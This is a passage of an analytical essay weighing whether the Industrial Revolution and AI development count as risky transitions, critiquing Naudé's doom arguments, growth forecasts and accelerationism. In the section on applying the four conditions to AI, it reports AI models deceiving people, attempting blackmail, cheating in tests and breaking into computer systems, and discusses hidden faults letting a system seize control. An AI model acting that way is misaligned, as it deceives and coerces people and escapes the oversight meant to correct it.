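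The effect becomes severe only if science almost always takes some fixed and very long time to appear. They find that implausible, since people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Their reassurance depends on a very long record, which a few centuries of industry cannot provide, and they say it does not extend to dangers our ancestors never faced.

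Lesser disasters are more useful evidence than survival, because people live to record them. If early industrial technology had come close to ending civilisation, we would expect to find smaller accidents of the same kind, such as a weapon or a machine whose effects spread across a continent and stopped only by luck. The nineteenth century has no known accident like this. That absence and the lack of any mechanism by which the technology could have ended civilisation are better reasons to call the period safe than the fact that civilisation survived.

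### The dangers that came later

The twentieth century does have such events. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed. The launch also needed the consent of Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla commander, who happened to be on board and refused. Ord puts the chance that the crisis would have led to nuclear war at between 10% and 50%. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite President Kennedy's estimate of at least one in three. On that estimate, even if only one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the extinction risk that year would have been about 1 in 3,000, more than four times their strictest limit on the yearly risk from natural causes.

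Ord dates the start of the dangerous period to the first atomic bomb. He estimates the risk of extinction or unrecoverable collapse during the twentieth century at about 1 in 100, a hundred times his estimate for natural causes. If these judgements are even roughly right, the risk stayed close to its natural level for well over a century after factories appeared and then rose sharply.

How far industrialisation caused the jump in risk depends on the hazard. The link is most direct for climate change, because the carbon dioxide comes from the same fuels that drove the first steam engines. But early industrialists released only a small part of it, and people have emitted most of it since 1950, when they already had nuclear physics and would soon have good scientific warnings. The scale of the emissions that the Industrial Revolution made possible therefore depended on the choices of later generations.

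Nuclear weapons needed industry in a different way. Physicists discovered fission in a laboratory, but making a bomb from it took enormous plants that no pre-industrial state could have built. Without the physics, another century of industrial growth would not have produced a bomb. Engineered pathogens are linked to industry more loosely still, because they depend on the discovery of the genetic code and on tools for reading and writing DNA. Industry supplied the wealth, instruments and chemicals that made this research possible, and fast transport would help an outbreak spread.

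Industrialisation was therefore probably necessary for all three dangers but not sufficient for any of them. Its necessity is a poor reason to date the danger from 1760, because agriculture and the scientific method were necessary too. Ord treats these as great transitions in their own right, which began about 10,000 and 400 years ago respectively. A better date for when the hazard rose is 1945. It is still reasonable to say that societies began to gather the means of self-destruction during the Industrial Revolution, provided this is not taken to mean that civilisation was already in peril.

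### Naudé's case for a terminal phase

In the discussion paper *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, the economist Wim Naudé (2026) argues that the Industrial Revolution began the final phase of human existence, which would be worse than a risky transition. He starts from an idea of the physicist Brandon Carter, who tried to explain why intelligent life appeared so late in the Earth's habitable lifetime by supposing that evolution had to pass several "hard steps". Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, defines a hard step as one that is unlikely to happen in the time available.

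If a step has a small chance λ of happening each year, the chance that it has happened after t years is roughly λt. For k such steps in a fixed order, the chance that all have happened is proportional to tᵏ. On the rare planets where every step happens in time, the last one comes on average after a fraction k/(k + 1) of the available time, which is halfway through for one step and about 86% of the way through for six. Intelligent life would then usually appear near the end of a planet's habitable period, as it has on Earth.

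Naudé applies this reasoning to human history. Modern humans existed for about 300,000 years before they industrialised, and industrialisation began independently only once. He infers that it also required hard steps and names six: a large population, accumulated knowledge, a shift to smaller and better-educated families, suitable institutions, a culture that applied science to technology, and cheap energy. He concludes that an event this difficult, like the emergence of intelligent life on a planet, probably came near the end of the time available.

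His list does not meet Carter's definition. In the growth theory from which he takes several of the steps, a larger population produces more ideas, better technology supports a larger population, and faster progress eventually makes education worthwhile. Each development makes the next more likely, so by the end we should expect the take-off. One step, the shift to smaller families, can hardly have been complete by 1700, because Britain's population surged during the Industrial Revolution and Allen finds little increase in schooling or literacy. Industry may also have begun only once merely because other countries copied it before they had time to invent it.

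An even more basic difficulty is that humanity has no known deadline like Carter's, which was the point at which the Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable. The late arrival of industry cannot establish one. Even if it could, six hard steps ending after 300,000 years would suggest a total of about 350,000 years. The remaining 50,000 years is much longer than any of the limits Naudé goes on to propose.

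#### The date and the number six

Naudé dates the start by finding the point from which world output follows a power law, a pattern in which a few very large values account for most of the total. He tries each possible starting value, fits a power law to everything above it, and measures the largest gap between the fitted curve and the data. The gap is smallest when he starts from output in 1700. Although his abstract ties this date to the six steps, the calculation uses only output figures.

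Those figures are weak before 1820, and 1700 is one of the few years in Naudé's table of early estimates, so the method's result may reflect how the data were compiled. He does cite separate research on occupations in England and Wales, which puts the main shift from farming to manufacturing between 1600 and 1700. But *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (Crafts, 2021) finds a gradual acceleration in Britain instead of a take-off, in which case there may be no precise starting date.

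The evidence for an exponent of six is weaker. If output before 1700 had grown as tᵏ, a regression on the data should recover k. Naudé's regression gives 0.6, a tenth of what his theory needs. He keeps the six and replaces the data with a calculated series, which shows what world output would have been each year if it had followed a sixth power between year 1 and 1700. The new series fits because he assumed the sixth power when calculating it, so it cannot support the theory.

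The regression would not have tested the theory in any case. In Carter's model, tᵏ describes the chance that all the steps have happened, and there is no reason for the size of the economy to follow the same curve. The estimated exponent also depends on the date from which time is measured. Naudé measures from year 1 of the calendar. Measuring from the first modern humans would give an exponent of more than 200 for the same rise in output.

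#### The comparison with cancer

Naudé next compares the economy to a tumour. In a standard model of cancer, a cell becomes malignant only after several mutations, so cancer is rare in youth and its incidence rises steeply with age. After the last mutation, the tumour grows exponentially until it reaches a "lethal burden", about a kilogram in humans. Naudé treats the six steps as the mutations and growth since 1700 as the tumour. He estimates that world output grew by 1.84% a year from 1750 to 2023, doubling about every 38 years.

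Exponential growth is too common for similar curves to show a similar cause. Savings in a bank grow in the same way. Unlike tumour cells, people can also notice the harm they are causing and respond by replacing coal with other sources of energy, restricting pollution, or having fewer children. Naudé is right that growth in energy use must eventually meet physical limits, but a civilisation does not necessarily die when its economy stops growing. His conclusion depends on growth continuing until it becomes lethal, which the tumour analogy assumes without giving a reason.

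#### The Doomsday Argument

Naudé gets a date from the Doomsday Argument, which tries to predict humanity's future from the number of people who have already lived. If everyone who will ever live were lined up in order of birth, and you were equally likely to be anywhere in that line, there would be a 50% chance that you were in its second half. About 117 billion people have been born so far. If you are in the second half, at most another 117 billion will follow, which would take 873 years at today's rate of 134 million births a year.

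Naudé's "900 years" is therefore the time by which the argument gives humanity an even chance of having ended, if births stay constant. He shows that the estimate depends heavily on this assumption, since the same number of births would last until about the year 5475 if the population fell to 2.9 billion by 2200 and then held steady.

The usual objection is that early humans would have made the same calculation and been badly wrong. Defenders can reply that some people must come early, and that half of everyone who ever reasons this way will still be right. Naudé quotes Bostrom's remark that philosophers have found no simple flaw in the argument. A more serious objection, which Naudé mentions only in a footnote, comes from the physicist Ken Olum. Suppose there are two possible futures, one with a total of 200 billion people and one with 200 trillion. Your place in the order of births is 1,000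 times more likely in the smaller one. But the larger one contains 1,000 times as many people, so if your existence counts as evidence, it favours the larger future by the same factor. The two effects cancel, and your original beliefs stay the same. Philosophers still dispute whether existence counts as evidence in this way.

The calculation would give the same result in a world with the same past and present births but no industry. Naudé applies a related rule, from the astrophysicist Richard Gott, to industrial civilisation. If you observe something at a random moment in its existence, there is a 95% chance that it will last for another 1/39 to 39 times its present age. Industrial civilisation is about 326 years old on Naudé's dating, which gives it between 8 and roughly 12,700 more years. Gott applied the rule to our species, which is about 200,000 years old, and got an upper limit of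 7.8 million years. Naudé treats the shorter limit as a correction to the longer one, but the shorter limit is for industrial civilisation, which could end, or turn into something else, while humanity continued.

#### The Great Filter

The last part of the case is that astronomers have found no sign of another civilisation, even though the universe contains a vast number of planets. The economist Robin Hanson proposed that a "Great Filter", a step that almost nothing gets past, must lie somewhere between lifeless matter and a civilisation that spreads through space. If the filter lies in the past, for instance at the origin of life, humanity has already been lucky, but if it lies ahead, humanity will probably fail as others have. Naudé suggests that industrialisation is the filter, because it starts growth that destroys civilisations before they can leave their planets.

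This is hard to reconcile with his first premise. If evolution had to pass six unlikely steps, intelligent life would be extremely rare, and that alone could explain why we see no sign of other civilisations. The harder those steps were, the less we need a future disaster to explain it.

Naudé's argument becomes more interesting without the hard steps. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) proposes that there may have been none. On this account, the Earth's surface was at first unfit for humans and for some of the life forms that had to come before them. Conditions changed in stages, and each kind of life appeared once the environment allowed it. Humans arrived late because the Earth became suitable late, and similar life elsewhere may be a likely result of how planets and life develop together.

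A similar account could explain the late arrival of industry. Industry needed large settled populations, which became possible only with agriculture, so the relevant wait may be nearer 10,000 years than 300,000. This would remove the main reason for thinking that industrialisation was very improbable and therefore close to humanity's end. Naudé replies that if intelligent life arises easily once conditions are right, there should be many civilisations, and the fact that astronomers have found none suggests that civilisations don't last long. This is a real problem for anyone who accepts the objection and hopes for a long future. But astronomers might also have found none because suitable planets seldom stay suitable for long enough, or because civilisations rarely travel or send detectable signals. And if something does destroy civilisations, it could be nuclear weapons or some technology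 not yet invented, so their apparent absence is no special reason to blame industrial growth.

### Applying the four conditions

The Industrial Revolution clearly changed society in kind, as the description requires. But the description also requires a raised hazard, and between 1760 and 1840 no machines, fuels or weapons could have ended civilisation. The transition was therefore not risky in the sense used here, although it was harsh for many people.

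A longer industrial era, running from the eighteenth century to the present, fits the description better. Its hazard has probably been above the natural level since 1945, and Arkhipov's refusal in 1962 shows that people's conduct can affect the outcome. It is still unknown whether the hazard will fall again, and the recovery of British wages after 1840 is no evidence that it will. Wages and health in Britain stagnated or worsened, then improved through investment, sewers and laws. The people who made those improvements could see what was going wrong and try again, which would be impossible after an existential catastrophe.

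## How far AI development resembles the Industrial Revolution

If AI development closely resembled the Industrial Revolution, that would be reassuring about survival, because no machine of 1800 could have ended civilisation, but less reassuring about wages and health. The risk to civilisation from AI development therefore depends mostly on how AI differs from steam engines and spinning machines.

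### Speed, thought and control

British output per worker rose by less than half in the sixty years to 1840. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that AI models took about two years to go from barely completing a line of code to writing nearly all the code of some engineers. These figures are not quite comparable, since one describes a whole economy and the other a single technology. Spinning machines also improved quickly, but building mills, canals and towns around them took generations.

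Industrial machines mostly replaced muscle, and people moved to work that machines could not do. In Amodei's account of farming, better ploughs made farmers more productive, and then threshing machines took over whole tasks while farmers did more of what was left. When machines do 90% of a job, a worker can do ten times as much of the other 10%. Eventually machines did almost all the farm work, and people left for factories and later for offices. About 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, compared with a few per cent now. Amodei expects AI to break this pattern because a system with the full range of human mental abilities would also be good at whatever new jobs appeared, though this depends on AI becoming that general.

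Industrialisation was partly self-reinforcing, since steam engines helped miners dig the coal that fuelled more engines. But people still had to design better engines, whereas AI models already write much of the code Anthropic uses to build their successors.

Control of AI may also be more concentrated. Thousands of mill owners competed in Britain, while only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced AI models. Amodei compares today's fortunes with that of the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller, whose wealth was about 2% of US GDP. The same share would now be about $600 billion, and Amodei put Elon Musk's fortune at roughly $700 billion before most of AI's economic effects were felt. However, he also believes that if one company did not build powerful AI, others would do so nearly as fast. If so, no company could count on a long lead, and a race between companies would be as much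 of a danger as a monopoly.

Some mistakes in AI are easier to correct than mistakes in early industry. When image models drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, developers fixed the problem within months, while British towns waited decades for sewers. But developers can fix only the faults they notice, and Amodei accepts that a fault could arise in training and stay hidden during testing. If such a fault allowed a system to take control from people permanently, people would have no chance to correct it.

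### Hanson's growth modes

Some economists think AI could change the whole economy's growth rate, as industry did. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes two million years of world output as three periods of steady growth, based on hunting, farming and industry. Output grew a few hundredfold in each period, and about a hundred times faster than in the one before. In the Fox Business interview *What the History of Humanity's 3 Great Accelerations Suggests About the Next One*, Hanson said the farming economy doubled about every thousand years. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, he puts the industrial doubling time at about 15 years and expects it to settle at about six.

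If another jump of similar size followed, world output might double in months or even weeks. Dividing a doubling time of 15 years by 60, the speed-up Hanson finds between farming and industry so far, gives three months. Dividing six years by 150, the speed-up he expects once the industrial transition is complete, gives about two weeks. His short note *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998) gave a range from one month to four years. Doubling in four years means growth of 19% a year, but an economy that doubled every two weeks would be about 67 million times larger after a year, which no economy on Earth could sustain.

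Three periods provide only two transitions from which to predict a third, and the early figures are poor. Nobody recorded output in the Stone Age, so Hanson relies on a series that the economist Brad DeLong extended backwards with population estimates. Hanson writes that the pattern only "weakly suggests" another jump.

Other researchers fit a single curve in which growth keeps accelerating. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output took to double, starting from the year 0: about 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The last of these doublings ended in 1975, and later ones have taken 20 years or more. This slowdown counts against a curve that always accelerates, but less against Hanson's model, which has long periods of steady growth. In a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, David Roodman replies that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation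 such as the Enlightenment. However, a researcher who had built one of these models conceded in a discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity* that the data may be too bad for elaborate mathematics to add much to ordinary argument.

### How AI could raise growth tenfold

A mechanism would be better evidence than a pattern in old data. Until richer families began to have fewer children, economic growth and population growth reinforced each other. AI could restore this feedback loop, because a company can spend extra income on computers that run more AI researchers, without waiting twenty years for children to grow up.

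In a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson considers whether economic growth could reach about 30% a year, roughly ten times the recent rate. Output would then double in under three years. He argues partly that we do not understand long-run growth well enough to rule this out. Growth has accelerated before, and he thinks 120 years of steady growth are too few to show that it can't do so again.

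Davidson also discusses the objections. Growth of 30% is far above any recorded rate for the world, and some of the models that predict it imply infinite output within a finite time. That is impossible, but such a model can still be accurate for the years before it breaks down. A more serious objection is that some work may be hard to automate. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI eliminates 90 of them. The remaining ten days limit the speed-up to tenfold, however capable the AI becomes. If half the time goes to clinical trials, building work or legal approval that AI cannot shorten, the limit is twofold.

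Explosive growth, if it happens, could also be brief because it would reach physical limits sooner. Naudé estimates that growth would reach these limits in less than 400 years on the present course, but about 26 years after the invention of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Those periods match the time output would take to grow a thousandfold at 1.84% and at 30% a year. The estimates assume that output cannot grow without energy use growing too.

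### The loop inside an AI laboratory

Before AI speeds up the whole economy, it might speed up AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out the loop as follows:

1. Researchers find better algorithms, which achieve the same capability with less computing power.
2. With these algorithms and the same computers, a company can train a more capable system.
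3. The more capable system does more of the research, so better algorithms arrive sooner.

Working against this is the tendency for discoveries to get harder once researchers have made the easy ones. To compare these forces, economists use elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Let *a* be the direct effect of existing algorithms on the pace of discovery. Let *b* be the effect of AI capability on that pace, and let *c* be the effect of better algorithms on AI capability. AI progress then accelerates by itself, without more researchers or chips, if

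*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

The product *bc* is the strength of the loop through AI, because a change in algorithms alters capability, which then alters research. Suppose *a* is 0.4, *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.8. A 1% improvement in algorithms then raises new progress by 0.8%, which is less than the 1% needed to keep the growth rate constant, so growth slows. If *b* rises to 1, new progress increases by 1.2% and growth accelerates. In industries from farming to semiconductors, *a* alone has been well below 1, so companies have needed more and more researchers to keep up the pace.

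The loop can also weaken as it runs. AI researchers may need experiments as well as ideas, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. A thousand AI researchers waiting for the same chips would achieve little more than a hundred would. Progress can stall if AI improves only part of the process. If two necessary stages of training cost the same and AI makes one of them free, the total cost falls only by half. A program that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can at best double in speed.

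Even a strong feedback loop in AI development might not speed up the wider economy. AI could become very good at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the result, while improving slowly at work that is harder to judge. Economic feedback might help, since AI companies can spend their revenue on chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues think this already happens within companies, but they expect larger economic loops to be slower.

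### AI as normal technology

The main opposing view is that a lack of invention rarely holds an economy back. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, based on his work with Kapoor, Narayanan distinguishes inventing a method from turning it into products and getting people to use them. A large language model is a method, and an AI code editor is a product built on it. People then have to learn what the product is good for, and organisations have to rearrange their work around it. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen, so he expects AI to transform the economy over decades.

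One model for AI adoption is electrification. According to a summary of *AI as Normal Technology*, electric motors date to the 1880s, but the large productivity gains in factories came in the 1920s. At first, many owners replaced a central steam engine with a large motor and left the rest of the factory unchanged. The gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the building around the flow of work. Better motors alone would not have brought that change much sooner. In the same way, even a self-improving AI system would affect hospitals or courts only when people there trusted it and the law allowed its use.

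Amodei agrees that some companies will take years to adopt AI, but thinks this will only delay its effects. He expects new firms to help the slower companies adopt it or to take their customers. Unlike the electric motor, AI could also plan its own introduction. That could remove delays caused by a lack of expertise, but not those caused by regulation or by having to wait for results in the physical world.

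The reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. A slow start would not rule out a faster pace later or a different kind of danger. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence about adoption is stronger on jobs and output than on catastrophe, because a single laboratory or criminal group using a dangerous system might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

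A technology can be normal in this sense and still do harm, as early industrialisation did to many workers and townspeople. In *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, Manheim adds that farming brought more food but also thousands of years of worse health. He offers odds of two to one that, even if superintelligence leads to a good future by 2040, people will widely agree that AI did more harm than good for some period. He admits that a few past revolutions are a small sample and that vaccines and modern sanitation brought benefits almost at once. Narayanan and Kapoor do not promise a smooth path either. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* points out that chatbots have already had harmful effects that surprised most observers, while some widely predicted harms, such as AI manipulating elections, have not materialised.

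### What the evidence of 2025 and 2026 supports

The research organisation METR measures AI progress by how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a system can complete half the time. Amodei cites its estimate of about four hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so capability has grown faster than researchers' means of measuring it. But a system that fails half the time needs supervision, and test tasks are tidier than most jobs. The trend is good evidence of rapid invention, which Narayanan does not deny, but it shows little about how fast the economy will change.

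AI companies also report large gains in their own research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a comparison of research decisions, its Claude Mythos Preview model did better than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing that went to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. These figures don't directly show how much faster the research became. More code isn't necessarily better, and OpenAI's figure measures its use of computing, not the results.

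Surveys have a similar weakness. Technical workers told METR that AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's researchers reported a fourfold gain. But a 2025 METR trial found that AI slowed experienced software developers down. The tools have improved since then, but the trial is still a good reason to be cautious about people's own estimates.

Cunningham and colleagues use the fourfold figure to test whether the research loop can sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests. In past data, multiplying training computation by about 2.7 added 6.5 points. If better algorithms have the same effect as more computation, one extra point requires algorithms about 15% better. Cunningham and colleagues assume that 15% more research effort produces 15% better algorithms, because algorithmic efficiency and research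 effort have each roughly tripled every year. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point adds at least 15% to research effort.

The actual gain per point seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. A fourfold productivity gain over 16 points is about 9% a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). A gain of 15% a point would have raised productivity more than ninefold.

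Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the researchers overestimated their gain, and people's work is only part of what research requires. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If people's work is also a third of research effort, a 9% gain in their productivity adds only about 3% to the total.

The 15% threshold is uncertain too. Another estimate they list puts algorithmic improvement at tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, which the 9% figure would exceed but the 3% figure would not. The 9% is also an average since early 2025, and the gain from each new point appears to be rising. The loop was probably not self-sustaining by September 2026 but could become so. Meanwhile, AI can still advance quickly because companies keep adding researchers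 and chips.

Forecasters disagree about how likely AI progress is to accelerate. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that a measure of AI progress combining computing power and better algorithms would grow three times as fast by 2029, while forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. That could happen without the threefold acceleration, because a system that replaced human researchers might still have to wait for chips.

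The wider economy shows much less change. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed more than 5,000 executives, and nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years. These are executives' impressions, and firms may benefit in ways their managers do not measure. But Amodei also doubts that productivity gains from AI yet explain much of US growth. He attributes AI's contribution to growth so far to spending on data centres, which companies build because they expect large returns later.

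Narayanan's account predicts the fast progress in laboratories and small effects elsewhere seen so far. The same pattern also fits the early stage of a self-improving loop, which would affect AI research before national output. The evidence therefore counts against the claim that explosive growth has begun, but does not yet show whether it will begin. Factories also gained little from electricity in its first few years.

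### Amodei's rite of passage

Amodei's essay is unusually direct in describing AI as a danger that civilisation must get through. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on the 38-page essay on 26 January, the day he published it. He takes his title from the film of Sagan's *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their "technological adolescence". Amodei calls AI a "rite of passage" and imagines the same story on thousands of planets. Each species faces industrialisation and nuclear weapons before its hardest and final test, which comes when it learns to build machines that think.

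To explain the danger of AI, Amodei asks readers to imagine that a country of 50 million people appears in about 2027, each more capable than any Nobel laureate and thinking ten times as fast as everyone else. A security adviser would want to know whether the country was hostile, whether terrorists could hire its citizens and whether a dictator could control it. Even if it were peaceful, it could put much of the world out of work. Amodei thinks such AI could be only one or two years away, but says his account is not meant to convey certainty or even likelihood.

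Amodei rejects the argument that advanced AI will inevitably seek power because power helps with almost any goal. In his experience, AI models pick up a range of humanlike characters from their training text rather than pursuing one fixed goal. He still thinks that some models could develop persistent and destructive behaviour for reasons nobody predicted. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Amodei dismisses the power-seeking argument by appealing to complexity and to his own experience. Häggström wants him to set out in detail any reasons that laboratory work has given him to expect a better outcome. The objection is fair, because complicated behaviour is harder to predict but not necessarily safer. Amodei's belief that humanity's odds are good is a judgement, and he leads a company that profits from continued AI development.

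### Applying the four conditions to AI

The best-supported condition is that people's conduct matters. Developers choose how to train and test their models, and those choices change how the models behave. Communities can also affect the pace of AI development, since local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The condition requires only that people can affect their chances of surviving powerful AI, so it can hold even if the arrival of such AI was inevitable, as Amodei thinks it probably was.

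The claim that AI will create a different kind of society is partly a forecast. AI has already changed how programmers work, but most firms report little difference. A society in which machines did most mental work would differ from ours as much as an industrial country differs from a farming one. This would require AI to become more general and reliable, and people to allow it into most kinds of work.

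The evidence that AI has raised the hazard rate is indirect. Amodei reports that AI models have deceived people, attempted blackmail and cheated in tests, and in 2026 AI agents broke into real computer systems. These cases show that developers do not fully control what they build, but not that any present system could cause an existential catastrophe. The claim that AI could cause one depends on a forecast of much greater capability, although developers can't safely wait for direct proof. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace, there may be more time to find and correct failures.

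The claim that the hazard will later fall is entirely a forecast. Amodei calls AI the final test and hopes that trustworthy systems will help people manage the dangers that follow, but he warns that a burst of scientific progress could bring new risks in biology and how people live. His hope, like Shulman's case for lasting safety, depends on AI staying aligned and on who controls it.

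## The accelerationist arguments and their premises

Accelerationism is a family of views that technological or economic development should go faster than it does now. This goes further than the common belief that economic growth is good. A finance minister can want more growth and still support strict licensing of laboratories that handle dangerous viruses, whereas an accelerationist usually regards attempts to restrain technology as dangerous in themselves. Accelerationists disagree about what to speed up and for whose benefit.

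### From Nick Land to d/acc

The British philosopher Nick Land developed the bleakest version in the 1990s. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land (2017) contrasts capitalism with a thermostat, which uses negative feedback to keep a room at one temperature. He thinks capitalism works by positive feedback, because commerce pays for industry, industry expands commerce, and each round makes the next one faster. He doesn't claim that this benefits people. He writes that the process "grows in order to grow" and that mankind is its "temporary host, not its master". He finds the same idea in Karl Marx, who supported free trade in an 1848 speech because he thought it would hasten revolution, and in the French writers Deleuze and Guattari, who proposed in 1972 to "accelerate the process" of the market. According to the art journal e-flux, a critic, Benjamin Noys, later coined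 the name "accelerationism" for thinkers who hoped to break through capitalism's limits by turning capitalism against itself.

In *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* (Critical Legal Thinking, 2013), Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek argue for keeping the technology developed under capitalism but replacing capitalism itself. They accuse Land of confusing speed with acceleration. Capitalism moves fast, they say, but always in the same direction, and it produces patent disputes and slightly better gadgets instead of shorter working hours or space travel. They would take over its factories, logistics and data systems and run them by combining planning with local initiative. One of their models is Project Cybersyn, Chile's attempt in the early 1970s to manage its economy with computers. They consider technology necessary but "never sufficient without socio-political action".

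Left accelerationism has critics on both sides. Land calls its distinction between capitalism and technological acceleration artificial, but this is true only because he defines capital as anything that keeps acceleration going. *Critique of Accelerationism* discusses an objection from the Italian theorist Franco Berardi, who thinks acceleration only makes capital more powerful. This is a real difficulty for Williams and Srnicek, who need workers or voters to gain control of the new technology before its owners use it to strengthen their own position.

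Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, appeared online in 2022. Its best-known founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, wrote as "Beff Jezos". In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, he and a co-founder known as Bayeslord describe companies, states and markets as "meta-organisms" that compete for energy and resources. The two founders want civilisation to grow in intelligence and energy use and to spread beyond the solar system. They have "no particular allegiance" to biological life, and Verdon expects minds to need a non-biological form to reach the stars.

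*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) is closer to ordinary enthusiasm for markets. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He wants cheap intelligence and a thousandfold increase in energy use, enough to support 50 billion people or more. He lists Land and Beff Jezos among his "patron saints", but insists that machines work for people, which is the opposite of Land's view.

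A month later Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered him in *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023), which proposed "d/acc", where the *d* stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. Buterin would speed up technologies that favour defence over attack without giving more power to a central authority, such as air filters, rapid vaccines and secure software. He compares the result to Switzerland, whose mountains helped it keep a loose and democratic government among stronger neighbours. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, observes that this is more than a call to stop, slow down or go faster. Buterin traces its core idea to differential technological development, so d/acc is accelerationist only about some technologies.

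### The argument from past progress

Accelerationists can point to the large rise in income and life expectancy since industrialisation. Buterin notes that the two world wars and the Spanish flu appear as dips in a chart of life expectancy, but that the twentieth century's gains from food, sanitation and medicine are much larger. To argue from this record for faster AI, accelerationists must also assume that AI will follow the same pattern as earlier inventions, and that having its benefits sooner is worth any extra danger.

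The first addition is the weak one. Almost all the inventions in the record could fail without ending civilisation, so the record shows only that technology does more good than harm when people can recover from the harm. *The technology bucket error*, on the EA Forum, describes someone who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe from AI and a 90% chance of abundance. That person can agree that technology is generally good and still refuse the gamble, because the stakes are high and the course would be hard to reverse.

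Accelerationists can reply that people also made dire predictions about earlier technologies. Buterin agrees that those pessimists were wrong on balance but does not extend the point to AI. He compares the arrival of minds more capable than ours to much rarer events, such as the origin of life or humans overtaking other apes. The many false alarms about railways and telephones are poor evidence about such an event.

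Andreessen also cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that inventors keep only about 2% of the value they create, and the other 98% goes to the rest of society. If that is right, the benefits of innovation spread widely, but its harms can too. A company that keeps 2% of the benefit may also bear only a small part of the damage when something goes wrong, so its decision to take a risk does not show that the risk is worth taking for everyone. Courts can make companies pay for many harms after they happen, but not for human extinction.

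### Technology as the cure for its own harms

Andreessen claims that there is no material problem, "whether created by nature or by technology", that more technology cannot solve. His examples are the Green Revolution for starvation, electric light for darkness, heating for cold, air conditioning for heat, the internet for isolation and vaccines for pandemics. Most of these problems existed long before modern technology, so the list is good evidence that inventions can overcome natural hardship, but little evidence for the harder claim that more technology can solve the problems technology creates.

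Buterin has better examples. London's air was filthy in the nineteenth century and again in the Great Smog of 1952, and is now far cleaner. The ozone layer is recovering from the chemicals that damaged it. He says that version N of a civilisation's technology often causes a problem that version N+1 fixes, but he denies that this happens by itself. Governments agreed to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals in the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels became cheap after people spent decades worrying about the climate and paying for research. Restrictions on the old technology were part of the solution to ozone damage, so the example is awkward for anyone who opposes restrictions in general.

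Each of these repairs also came after the damage, sometimes decades after. A society could live with smog while it learned how to remove it, but a fix in version N+1 comes too late if version N can kill everyone. *AI acceleration*, by James Pethokoukis, who writes the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, argues more generally that rich and technically advanced societies don't need perfect plans because they can respond to dangers they did not foresee. This is a good reason to want wealth before an earthquake or an ordinary epidemic, but it again assumes that enough people survive to respond. For the worst dangers the defence has to come first, and general acceleration doesn't ensure that it will, because it speeds up the threat as well.

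### Whether anyone can stop a technology

The argument from inevitability has three steps:

1. If a technology is physically possible and useful enough, somebody will eventually develop it.
2. No country or company can prevent all the others from doing so.
3. Restraint therefore only decides who gets the technology first, and the careful should make sure that it is them.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that scientific advances eventually happen unless the laws of physics prevent them. *Where Is This All Heading?* (2024), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, quotes him alongside the AI researcher Rich Sutton, who considers intelligent machines "a near-term inevitability". Altman's statement is very hard to refute because "eventually" covers a technology arriving in 2030 or in 2130, yet a century's delay could give people time to prepare. The argument needs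 the stronger claim that nobody can delay a useful technology for long enough to matter. Several technologies provide a test of that claim.

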